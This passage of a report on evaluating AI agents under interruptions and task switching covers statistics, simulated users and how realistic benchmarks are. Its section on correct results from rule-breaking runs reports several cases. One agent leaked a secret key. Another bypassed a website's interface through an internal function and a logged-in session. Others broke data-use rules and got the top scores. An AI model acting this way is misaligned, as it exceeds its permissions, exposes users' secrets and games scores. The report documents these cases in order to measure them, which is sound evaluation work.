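| System | Excel (11 tasks) | Word (9) | PowerPoint (7) | Several applications (19) | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (4.3%) |
| Planning, context management and summaries added | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 (8.7%) |
| Tools for planning, tracking and reflection added | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 (8.7%) |
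| Demonstrations added | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 (15.2%) |

Three of the five additional successes appeared when the demonstrations were added. A demonstration shows an agent how to do a kind of task, which would help even without an interruption, but it doesn't show where the agent stopped in the audit. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about resumption. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the sub-agents, because no step adds or removes them alone.

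Even the total gain is uncertain, because the UFO2 results mentioned earlier conflict. The full system has seven successes in both tables, so CORPGEN's gain was either two or five tasks.

Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports a 3.5-fold improvement at 46 tasks, but the 15.2% completion rate behind that figure comes from separate sessions of 7 to 19 tasks. When all 46 tasks shared one session, CORPGEN with UFO2 completed four, compared with two for UFO2 alone.

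### How much of the loss belongs to the harness

The Switch-SWE add-on gives the best evidence that a harness can cause much of a switching loss. It organised the history better while the model, files and tests stayed the same, and DeepSeek's 15-point loss disappeared. The model could keep five tasks apart with this history, though a buyer who saw only the original result might have concluded that it couldn't.

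How far this extends to other agents is unknown. Chang and colleagues tested the add-on on two of the seven models, those with the largest and smallest losses. But both ran in OpenCode, and nobody has shown how much of the loss a similar add-on would recover for the other five, which ran in four other harnesses.

Other experiments find large effects from context management with the model held fixed. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), written by the developer of a compaction tool, reports that turning the tool on raised the share of bugs fixed in long sessions by 12.3 percentage points for one mid-sized model. Without compaction, a session fails once it outgrows the context window. The gain disappeared under a tight time limit.

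The same change can help one model and hurt another. Salle and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries for agents reproducing research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as it had with its own summaries, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The harness has to suit the model, so a developer can't assume that a context manager tested with DeepSeek will work for every agent.

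A completely separate session for each task would prevent details from mixing, but linked tasks need to share some information. Tian and colleagues had agents work in parallel on pairs of changes that affected the same code, each in its own copy of the project. In nine of ten pairs, the changes passed their tests separately. After the software combined them, an average of only 33.3% passed over three runs. Adding a trial merge raised this to 63.3%. In the trial merge, an agent saw the other's changes and repaired conflicts before the final merge. In the invented firm, a separate session for the budget plan might never receive the 11:30 message, and would then start from a total that still includes travel.

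## What the scores measure and how to isolate a stressor

When an agent fails an interrupted task, the failure alone does not show that the agent could otherwise do the task or that the interruption made it fail. The agent might have failed without the interruption too, or failed only because the session was longer.

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a stressor's effect has to be defined as a change in the probability of completion. Let p₀ be an agent's chance of completing a task without the stressor, and p₁ its chance with it. The effect of the stressor on that task is p₀ − p₁, and a benchmark estimates the average of this difference over many tasks. This is easier to measure in agents than in people, because a tester can reset an agent and give it the same task again, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

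Even a well-measured difference can have several explanations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether a study measures what it claims to. To get the best rating, a study has to distinguish its target from similar abilities and deal with alternative explanations, such as memorised answers. In a simulated office, at least five things can lower the score when work is interrupted:

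| Cause | How it lowers the score | Example from the invented day |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text | The model has more history to process and recalls details less accurately | Chat messages from the meeting fill the context window |
| Extra work | Other tasks leave behind files, decisions or running programs that interfere | The agent attaches the draft budget to the audit |
| Less time per task | Other tasks use up time or steps | The meeting takes half an hour from the audit |
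| Missing information | A requirement never reaches the agent, or compaction removes it | A summary leaves out the message about travel |
| Switching itself | The agent leaves a task unfinished and resumes it incorrectly | The agent continues at payment 150 instead of 141 |

The experiments described so far separate these causes only partly. CORPGEN's workload test, for instance, changed text, work and time together.

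### Four sessions that separate the causes

A tester can separate most of the causes by running the same task in four kinds of session. Here A is the task that counts, B and C are other tasks, and the numbers mark successive requests. The results are invented:

| Session | Order of work | Completed, out of 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | A1, A2, A3, submit | 105 |
| Padded | unrelated text, A1, A2, A3, submit | 101 |
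| Others first | B1, B2, C1, C2, A1, A2, A3, submit | 92 |
| Interleaved | A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2, A3, submit | 76 |

The agent's completion rate is 14.5 percentage points lower in the interleaved sessions than when it does A alone. Unrelated text accounts for 2 of these points, and doing other work accounts for another 4.5. The remaining 8 points appear only when the agent leaves A unfinished and comes back to it. A tester who ran only the first and last sessions would probably attribute all 14.5 points to switching.

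The padding has to be as long as the history of B and C is when the agent starts on A, after any compaction. It should also be about as hard to ignore as that history. A record of somebody's work on another project would be a fairer comparison than random sentences.

The position of the padding also matters. In the interleaved session, other work separates A's requests, so the 8 points include any effect of the first request being much further back in the history. To measure that effect, the tester could put unrelated text between A1, A2 and A3 without giving the agent any other task.

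Time should be controlled separately by giving each of A's requests the same allowance in all four sessions. Work on B must not count against it. Setting the allowance in model calls instead of seconds keeps slower calls in a long session from distorting the result. To measure the effect of a time shortage, the tester can repeat the "alone" session with half the allowance.

To test for missing information, the harness can repeat all of A's requirements whenever the agent returns to the task. If the interleaved result then rises from 76 to about 92, the agent had probably lost a requirement. If it stays near 76, the agent made mistakes despite having the requirements. But a reminder can help even when nothing is missing, so the "others first" session needs the same reminder.

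None of this works if the agent never encounters the stressor. For individual runs, *OSWorld 2.0* therefore labels a difficulty "handled" if the agent reached it and coped, "blocked" if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent failed earlier for another reason or found a shortcut around it. If an agent finishes the audit at 9:05 and then attends the 10:00 meeting, the interruption is untested, even if the agent's score is perfect.

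A test can also contain shortcuts that let an agent score points without the intended ability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks with such shortcuts in a benchmark called AutoLab. In 19 of them, the cause was hidden state that the agent could reach or a flaw in the scoring software. Some agents solved such tasks honestly, but the paper argues that a valid test can't depend on agents choosing to do so. In an office simulation, an agent that could open the file of scheduled events would know about the 11:30 message at 9:00.

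### Comparing the same tasks with and without the stressor

Once the sessions have run, the tester has to work out how much of the difference could be chance. The next example takes its totals of 105 and 76 from GPT-5.6 Sol's results in Switch-SWE, but the numbers in the four inner cells are invented:

| | Succeeded when switched | Failed when switched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded uninterrupted | 65 | 40 | 105 |
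| Failed uninterrupted | 11 | 84 | 95 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The agent lost 40 tasks and gained 11, so the net loss is 29 out of 200, or 14.5 points. With L tasks lost, G gained and n in total, the standard error of the loss is

√(L + G − (L − G)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(51 − 29² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.034,

or about 3.4 points. A 95% interval runs from about 8 to 21 points.

If the switched sessions had used a different set of 200 tasks with the same totals, the standard error would be

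√(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) = 0.049,

or 4.9 points, and the interval would run from about 5 to 24. Using the same tasks helps because a very hard task fails in both sessions and so adds nothing to the difference. Without pairing, the tester would need about 415 tasks in each group to reach the same precision.

The two success rates alone don't determine the paired error, so testers who publish only those rates leave out information that readers need. If the agent had lost 29 tasks and gained none, the error would be 2.5 points. If its two results on a task were unrelated, it would lose about 65 and gain about 36, and the error would be 4.9 points, so pairing would have no benefit.

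Other work may occasionally teach the agent something useful, but most of the 11 gained tasks are probably due to luck. If so, some of the 40 losses are too, and nobody can tell which ones from a single pair of runs.

Results on individual test cases can vary widely between runs even when the average score is stable. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the same set-up with GLM-5.1 five times. Of its 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. The overall score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

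### How many runs are enough

Detecting small differences between agents takes many more runs than most benchmarks provide. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of its runs they used. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

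*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites the same experiment's estimate that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs, and a one-point difference about 36. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting GLM-5.3's 1.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 in the switched coding sessions would therefore take about 16 runs of each model on 500 tasks, or about 40 on Switch-SWE's 200, if results on those tasks vary as much from run to run.

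Dividing a loss among several causes also takes more data than detecting it. In the four-session example, suppose that 51 tasks change their result between each session and the next. The difference between consecutive sessions then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 8-point loss from switching would still be unlikely to be chance, but the 2 points from text and the 4.5 from extra work could both be. Running every session four times would roughly halve the standard errors if most of the changes come from random variation between runs.

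*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, keep its components from distorting one another, run several trials per item and report the uncertainty. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

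For agents, NAAIMES refers readers to several other documents, including a draft by NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on that draft by 31 March 2026.

Published benchmarks often don't follow this advice. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena and the original OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that reported scores without confidence intervals, and attributes the omission to the high cost of running agents. A tester with a limited budget can still report how many tasks were lost and gained, which takes no extra runs.

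### Why a weak agent seems robust

An agent that completes 5% of its tasks without interruption can lose at most 5 points when interrupted, however badly it copes. Chang and colleagues therefore advise reading the loss alongside the absolute score. In the switched coding sessions, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost few points, but they amounted to about 22% of its successes, the same share as Claude Opus 5 lost.

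Dividing the loss by the uninterrupted score makes agents easier to compare, but the result is less certain when that score is low. In a 200-task test, one extra failure changes the relative loss by 10 percentage points for an agent that completed ten tasks without interruptions, and by 1 point for an agent that completed 100.

Keeping only the tasks that an agent completed without interruption, to ensure that it can do them, exaggerates the loss from interruptions. Suppose an agent completes every task with a probability of 80%, and interruptions have no effect. If the tester keeps the tasks that the agent completed and runs them again with an interruption, about 20% will fail. To avoid this, the tester should use one set of uninterrupted runs to choose the tasks and a new set to measure the baseline.

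Tasks can also be too easy. An agent that has plenty of time and needs only a few facts may complete everything with or without the interruption, though a harder version of the same task might reveal a large loss.

### Completion, partial credit, cost and recovery

How much an interruption appears to hurt an agent depends on the score used. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have about 27 checkpoints on average. If an agent passes each checkpoint independently with a probability of 95%, and an interruption lowers this to 93%, the checkpoint score falls by 2 points. The chance of completing a whole 27-checkpoint task falls by 11 points, from 0.95²⁷ = 25% to 0.93²⁷ = 14%.

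Full completion is closer to what an employer wants, because a budget with one wrong number may be useless. But when tasks are very hard, the completion rate can hide the harm a stressor does. In one *OSWorld 2.0* analysis, none of the four models completed any of the 17 longest tasks, each expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. An interruption couldn't have lowered that completion rate, but it could still have lowered a checkpoint score.

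Cost can change the order of the agents again. These are results from the original experiments, and the last column divides the cost per task by the completion rate:

| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |
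| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | about $50 |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind it on full completion. MiniMax M3 has the lowest cost per completed task, but it fails more than 95% of the time, and that figure excludes the cost of finding and repairing its failures. If an agent completes as many tasks after an interruption but spends twice as much, the interruption has affected it in a way the success rate doesn't show.

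Recovery time is harder to define. Chang and colleagues count the tokens and calls that an agent uses after it returns to a task, but this count includes the new work that each request requires. A better measure would be the difference between this count and the tokens and calls that the agent uses for the same requests in the uninterrupted session. The tester could also count the calls between the agent's return and its first useful change, similar to how researchers measured edit lag in programmers.

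An agent that starts editing at once, without rereading the requirements, will have a short recovery time even if it repeats an old mistake. Recovery time therefore means little unless the tester also reports whether the agent finished the task correctly.

### Judging the file or the record of the work

Testers can have software or a language model judge whether a task succeeded, using either the finished files or a trace, the record of what the agent did. In preliminary experiments separate from CORPGEN, Jaye and colleagues found that judgements based on output files agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time, while language models' judgements based on traces and screenshots agreed only about 40% of the time.

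The gap is large, but Jaye and colleagues give no sample size or details of the tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of the gap is plausible because a screenshot of a spreadsheet, for example, may show only 30 of the 300 payments.

Judging traces may make agents look worse than they are. It can also make them look better. When a language model alone judged Gaia2 runs, it passed many that had failed. A tester therefore can't correct for a poor judge by adding a fixed number of points.

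Language models can be reliable judges of narrow questions. *OSWorld 2.0* compared four models' judgements with people's on saved results from 20 tasks, using yes-or-no checklists. The models agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints. Ordinary code does most of the scoring, and model judgements contribute 11.5% of the total score.

A check of the final result can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the user. The trace helps a tester find such cases. UIUC Kang Lab, which publishes a checklist for agent benchmarks, recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome. For an interrupted audit, the file shows whether the total is correct, while the trace may show that the agent checked 140 payments twice.

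### Correct results from runs that broke the rules

A correct file doesn't show what else the agent changed or disclosed. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore includes separate safety reports, outside the main score, for some of its tasks. These cover side effects such as leaked passwords, damaged documents, expanded access rights and programs left running.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab. The researchers had planted fake credentials in the project. The agent opened a file of credentials and called them "not relevant", then read a program that contained another secret key. More than 300 steps later, it uploaded that program with the key still inside. The agent received the full score, 1.0, for the task, but the safety report recorded a leak.

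The user hadn't explicitly told the agent to remove keys, but most employers would expect an assistant to do so.

The researchers found other problems by reading the traces. In a hotel-booking task, a moving pop-up kept getting in GPT-5.5's way. The agent searched the website's code, found an internal function that opens the checkout page, and called it using the browser's logged-in session. It ended on the right page with the right room and also scored 1.0.

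Whether this was wrong is debatable, because the user got the requested room and the agent stopped before entering personal details. *OSWorld 2.0* treats it as crossing a boundary, because customers are meant to use the website's visible buttons. Either way, the score is not evidence that the agent can handle a moving pop-up.

GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45. Opus mostly did this by changing system settings. The counts include actions that differ greatly in seriousness, from force-quitting a frozen program to reusing login credentials.

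Runs in which an agent breaks the rules can get the highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent broke rules about which data it could use, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores. The score was the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

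This matters especially for interruptions because, in the real coding sessions described earlier, summaries were much more likely to lose an instruction about what not to touch than one about what to build. After the meeting, an agent might still report the right total but "correct" payment categories in the finance system because it has forgotten that it was only allowed to read them. A test that checks only the audit file would record no loss. To catch the change, the tester has to compare the finance system before and after each run, both interrupted and uninterrupted, and count every unauthorised change.

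## How closely the simulations match production work

It makes sense to judge a simulated workplace's realism separately for the tasks, the timing of events, the people and the consequences of mistakes, because a simulation can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. TheAgentCompany runs real office programs, but no colleague interrupts the agent with new work. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a vending business where deliveries fail and suppliers act against the agent's interests, but there are no managers or colleagues.

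### What well-known benchmarks leave out

Few well-known benchmarks include the conditions that make office work difficult. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, looked for six of these conditions in 522 prominent benchmarks. They drew the sample from two public indices, from conference papers that received an award or a prominent presentation slot, and from the tests that at least two of five large AI companies report for their models. For comparison, they examined 523 conference benchmarks whose titles and abstracts suggested an organisation or a game.

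| Condition | What it means | Prominent benchmarks | Organisational or game-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The work depends on what somebody else does | 4% | 32% |
| Information structure | Knowledge is spread across people or systems, or sources conflict | 13% | 52% |
| Authority structure | Somebody has the right to decide, approve or override | 5% | 16% |
| Temporal structure | Order, deadlines, waiting or interruptions matter | 7% | 34% |
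| Incentive structure | Others have different aims, or the agent bears consequences | 8% | 37% |
| Changing environment | Relevant conditions change during the work | 9% | 34% |
| At least one of the six | | 23% | 77% |

Interruptions are rarer still, and were the main temporal condition in two of the prominent benchmarks and three of the others. In eight of the prominent ones, new requirements arrived partway through the task. Coverage is growing, though, with 33% of the prominent benchmarks published in 2026 including at least one of the six conditions, compared with 2% (one of 49) of those published before 2023.

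The 4% for task interdependence covers only links between the work of different people or agents, a narrower category than the dependencies discussed earlier. It would exclude an audit that supplies the total for the same agent's budget plan, or a chain of bugs that one agent fixes in order.

Claude Opus 5.5 did the coding. It read each benchmark's paper, or a web page if there was no paper, and had to support every "yes" with an exact quotation. It did not see the tasks, so a condition the paper or page doesn't mention counts as absent.

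When Barres and colleagues repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the codes. This measures consistency, not accuracy, and agreement would be high even by chance when nearly every answer is "no". Among the prominent benchmarks, only 7.5% of the answers were "yes", and two runs that assigned "yes" at random at that rate would agree 86% of the time.

Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation and stands to benefit from a finding that existing tests are inadequate. The small percentages are probably roughly right, since others can check them against the quotations, but differences of a few points between conditions mean little.

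A benchmark can use realistic tasks without any of the six conditions. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use real professional work, but the agent works alone and has all the materials from the start.

### Where the tasks come from

*OSWorld 2.0*, by contrast, has an environment that changes during some tasks, but few of its tasks come directly from people who do the work for a living. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and trying out the software. They took ideas from Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own working lives, and a second annotator checked every draft.

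Interviews supplied only a small fraction of the tasks, although the paper's introduction describes "real professional scenarios surfaced through expert interviews and trained-annotator research". The interviews produced good tasks but took too much effort to scale. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents misjudged how complex a task needed to be and seldom supplied missing details later. A language model proposed many tasks quickly, but they had unrealistic files, unrelated operations strung together, and loopholes an agent could exploit.

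The researchers relied on annotators because companies rarely publish complete workflows, which often contain confidential data or depend on private tools. The tasks are realistic in length, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person, and roughly two thirds require at least two applications. But someone who learned insurance claims from a tutorial may know the official procedure but not the exceptions that take up a claims handler's day. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the benchmark, so its average score is a weaker measure of performance in finance or administration.

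Testers can instead start from recordings of real work. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, just under 1%, into tasks. They excluded sessions whose main result depended on something outside the project, such as deploying software or managing a live service, and sessions in which the programmer had written most of the final change.

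This selection makes the results checkable, but it removes a large part of what people use agents for. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 25% of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project, and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code or finding faults. Developers asked for help understanding existing code (18% of requests) more often than they asked for new code (12%).

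### When real users interrupt

Designers usually time interruptions for convenience or control. In InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues insert the interrupting message at a fixed point in the agent's progress. Trainee-Bench places meetings on a generated timeline, and Switch-SWE changes tasks after each request. These schedules can show how an interruption affects an agent, but not how often interruptions would happen at work.

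SWE-Together comes closer, because the content and order of the user's messages follow a recorded session. After each of the agent's turns (everything it does between two user messages), a language model playing the user decides whether to send a message or stay silent, so the timing can differ from the original. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) explain in *SWE-WhatIf* that a recorded message may make no sense to a different agent. For example, a user's objection that the first agent saved a change to the project too early would not apply to an agent that had waited.

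The simulated user in SWE-Together also can't interrupt the agent during a turn. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but they corrected, rejected or complained about the result after roughly 46%. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so users could usually wait for it to finish. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, which gives users more reason to interrupt an agent that is doing the wrong job.

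Anthropic's research suggests that users interrupt agents more often as they gain experience. According to the summary *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%, while the share of sessions in which the agent may act without asking for approval rises from about 20% to over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the second change as a comparison between new users and those with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users apparently stop approving every step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. They may also set harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions even if their habits stayed the same.

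People often interrupt because of something the agent did. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users stepped in when an agent repeated a useless action or seemed about to make a mistake they could not undo. Some noticed a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, only when they saw the agent go against it. A better agent would therefore get fewer interruptions of this kind. Giving every agent the same interruptions makes a comparison fair, but it may overstate how often a good agent would be interrupted in production work.

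Users are also less likely to change their goal completely than to keep it and repeatedly correct the details. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers" in only 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. Additions and revisions, such as the 11:30 message about travel payments, are therefore probably better models of this work than a manager who abandons the audit.

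Meetings and requests from third parties don't depend on what the agent has just done, so testers could take their timing from calendars and message logs. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) proposes giving simulated employees real calendar data, such as a morning of back-to-back meetings, with the staff's consent. Its purpose is to predict how employees would react to a change at work, not to test agents.

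### Simulated customers and real ones

Much of the evidence on simulated people comes from τ-bench, the customer-service test that preceded τ²-bench. A language model normally plays the customer, but researchers can use a real person instead and keep the agent, task and scoring the same.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants on 18 shopping tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent. The agent had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and the study included three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. On the tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States. On those where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time instead of 60%. The average gap across all levels was 15.1 percentage points.

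Part of the first gap could be chance, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that the agent had failed every time. An agent that normally succeeds 30% of the time has a 0.7⁵ = 17% chance of failing five times in a row. The second gap is harder to explain by chance, because the agent averaged 68% on all the shopping tasks, and chance would more likely have raised the 60% than lowered it. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the results a lot.

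The agent also did worse with some groups of people. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively. A tester who uses one simulated customer for everybody would miss this difference. Changing the model simulating the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 also raised the same agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%.

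Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They scored similarity to people from 0 to 100 on six measures and averaged them. Comparing separate groups of people with one another gave a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall:

| Measure | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
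|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they share information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Simulated customers tended to give all their information at once, show little real uncertainty and change course after an agent's mistake without complaining. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. But in the table, simulated and real customers differ much more in style than in success rates. A simulator may be good enough for measuring how often an agent completes a clear request but a poor test of whether the agent can get a usable answer from a vague manager.

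Using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 66.0, below the smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The participants in both studies were playing customers, with instructions and none of their own money at stake. A colleague might assume more shared knowledge than a customer would. For example, a real manager at the 10:00 meeting might mention "the plan" once, in passing, and expect the agent to know which budget it was for.

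Kim and colleagues compared simulated users of coding agents with the people they imitated. Sixteen programmers supplied recorded sessions, then read new versions in which a simulated user took their place. They said 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. The study also found that in 96% of replays using SWE-Together's approach, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, usually because no recorded message suited the new situation. The exact share is uncertain because a language model did the labelling.

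### Mistakes that reach nobody

If an agent emails a wrong budget in a simulated office, the tester records a failure and resets the mailbox. Nobody spends the money or has to explain the error to a client. AutoBuddy-Bench also authorises every change in advance, so the agent never has to wait for permission.

This lack of approval steps is less artificial than it used to be. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most requests were probably harmless, but many users seem to have approved them out of habit. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to a mode that asks less often. Each remaining request still stops the work until somebody answers, and simulations seldom include this delay. Waiting for another person or agent was the main temporal condition in only three of the 522 prominent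 benchmarks.

A benchmark that stops once the program works would miss later rewrites and any security weaknesses in the code. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents produced remained in the version that users saved. The agents or the users rewrote or deleted the rest. When agents had written nearly all the code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written it all. The two sets of code may have come from different kinds of software, so who wrote the code may not explain the whole difference.

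Companies limit the harm from agents' mistakes by keeping people involved. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and someone was available to catch them. Even when outside customers used the system, an expert usually checked its output.

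### A separate session for each task

The production agents that Pan and colleagues studied worked in short, controlled stretches. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a predefined workflow, in which developers fix the order of the main steps. Fifteen had agents that could run in the background, and some processed their work in hourly or overnight batches.

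These findings support a serious objection to tests of task switching. When a new job arrives, the software can open a separate session for it. The agent doing the audit never sees the meeting request, so it can't lose its place or confuse the two jobs. An overnight batch of invoices is even simpler, because nobody interrupts it to schedule a meeting. On this view, the losses in Switch-SWE come from putting five tasks into one conversation, which a sensible developer would avoid.

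The objection holds for much of the work that companies had automated by 2025. It is also consistent with the Switch-SWE add-on, which removed most or all of the loss in two models by separating the histories. An agent's score on interrupted tasks therefore matters little to a company that processes independent invoices.

Separate sessions help less when tasks use the same records. Every task in AutoBuddy-Bench had a fresh session, but Chen and colleagues still had to exclude up to seven tasks per run because of conflicts. That is a lot for such a light workload, since the 120 tasks were spread over 94 working days and only 26 came after another task on the same day.

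A new message also has to reach every session it affects. The 11:30 message about travel affects both the audit and the budget plan, so a person or another agent has to know about both jobs to make sure it reaches both sessions. The company can avoid the switching problem by employing a coordinator to do this, but if an agent does it, that agent has to keep track of several unfinished tasks.

Even a single task often takes more than one exchange. Users in SWE-chat responded to about half of all turns with an interruption, a correction or a complaint. An agent that started a fresh session for each response would have to recover the earlier work from files or notes. In the handover experiments described earlier, agents without a good account of the previous work repeated much of it.

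Companies are also starting to offer agents that stay available across many jobs. Barres and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Tag as an example of an AI colleague and Meta's Muse as a personal agent. Both appeared in 2026, after Pan and colleagues finished collecting their data, so the short workflows of 2025 may no longer be typical. A long-lived assistant can still delegate each job to a separate session. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent handed at least one task to a sub-agent. But the main agent must keep track of the tasks it has delegated, recognise when a later message changes one of them and combine the results.

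How much the objection matters for a company depends on how closely its tasks are linked. The company could count how often two open tasks use the same record and how often one message affects more than one task. If both are rare, separate sessions solve most of the problem.

### Comparing test rankings with real users

Realism would matter less if simulation scores still predicted how agents perform at work. In a small test of this for coding, Kim and colleagues ranked five models using their own simulated users and compared the result with three published rankings. SWE-Together's ranking is also based on simulated users, DeepSWE's on complete tasks with no user, and Agent Arena's on sessions with real users.

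| Model | Agent Arena | SWE-WhatIf | SWE-Together | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

They measured how well each of the other rankings agreed with Agent Arena's using Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. Without ties, it is

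τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Five models form ten pairs. SWE-WhatIf ranks nine pairs in the same order as Agent Arena and one in the opposite order, so τ = 0.8. SWE-Together ranks two in the opposite order, so τ = 0.6. DeepSWE has a tie, which requires a slightly different formula and gives τ = 0.53.

The tests with simulated users therefore agreed better with real users, but SWE-WhatIf ranked only one more pair of models the same way as real users than SWE-Together did. A random ranking of five models would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time and 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. Agent Arena also measures how agents fare with its own users, not whether they save a company money or reduce its mistakes.

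The models ranked differently when requests arose during the work, such as a fix that a user asks for only after a test fails. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks without such requests and fourth on the 23 tasks with them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from fourth to first. If this holds up, a test that gives the agent all the requirements at the start could lead a company to choose the wrong agent for work in which they emerge gradually. But the two groups contain different tasks, and each model did each task only once.

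The score behind the SWE-WhatIf rankings combines the quality of the result with the effort it demanded from the user:

score = share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) ÷ (messages from the simulated user + 1).

An agent that meets 65% of the goals after five messages, when the real user sent six, scores 76 (65 × 7 ÷ 6). Opus and Sonnet met almost the same share of goals, 65.3% and 65.1%, and Opus ranked higher mainly because it needed fewer messages. A company that cares only about the finished code might see no reason to prefer Opus.

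A comparison of agents' performance in simulated and real office work is still missing. Trainee-Bench, CORPGEN and AutoBuddy-Bench rank agents inside their simulations, which doesn't establish that the best one would also do best in a real finance department. A company could test this by giving several agents both a simulated week and a set of real assignments, and asking managers to judge the real results without knowing which agent produced them. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and instead relied on expert feedback or compared versions of their agent in use.

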